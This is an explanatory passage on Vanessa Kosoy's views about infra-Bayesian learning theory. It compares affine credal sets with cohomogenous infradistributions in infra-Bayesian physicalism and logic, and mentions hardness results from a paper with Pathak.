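Kosoy has said that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice than a good update rule. Her early results on learning pointed to affine credal sets, a narrower class than crisp infradistributions. But another part of the theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, seemed to her to work better with cohomogenous infradistributions, in which some probability may be missing and the missing part counts as a payoff of 1. Hypotheses in infra-Bayesian physicalism describe the universe and the computations it runs rather than one agent's observations.

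In infra-Bayesian logic, where hypotheses play the role of propositions, she saw advantages in both cohomogenous infradistributions and affine sets. Cohomogenous infradistributions have a continuous "and", meaning that a small change in either hypothesis changes their combination only a little. Credal sets don't have this property. For example, "heads has probability at most ½" and "heads has probability at least ½" have one distribution in common, but if the second bound rises to 0.51 they have none. She thought affine sets might allow efficient algorithms.

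The paper with Pathak supports that hope when arms and outcomes form balls, but when the outcomes form a simplex, even planning with affine hypotheses can be NP-hard. Kosoy made these remarks when she had only begun to work on learning algorithms. She thought some synthesis of the two classes might be possible but said she did not know.
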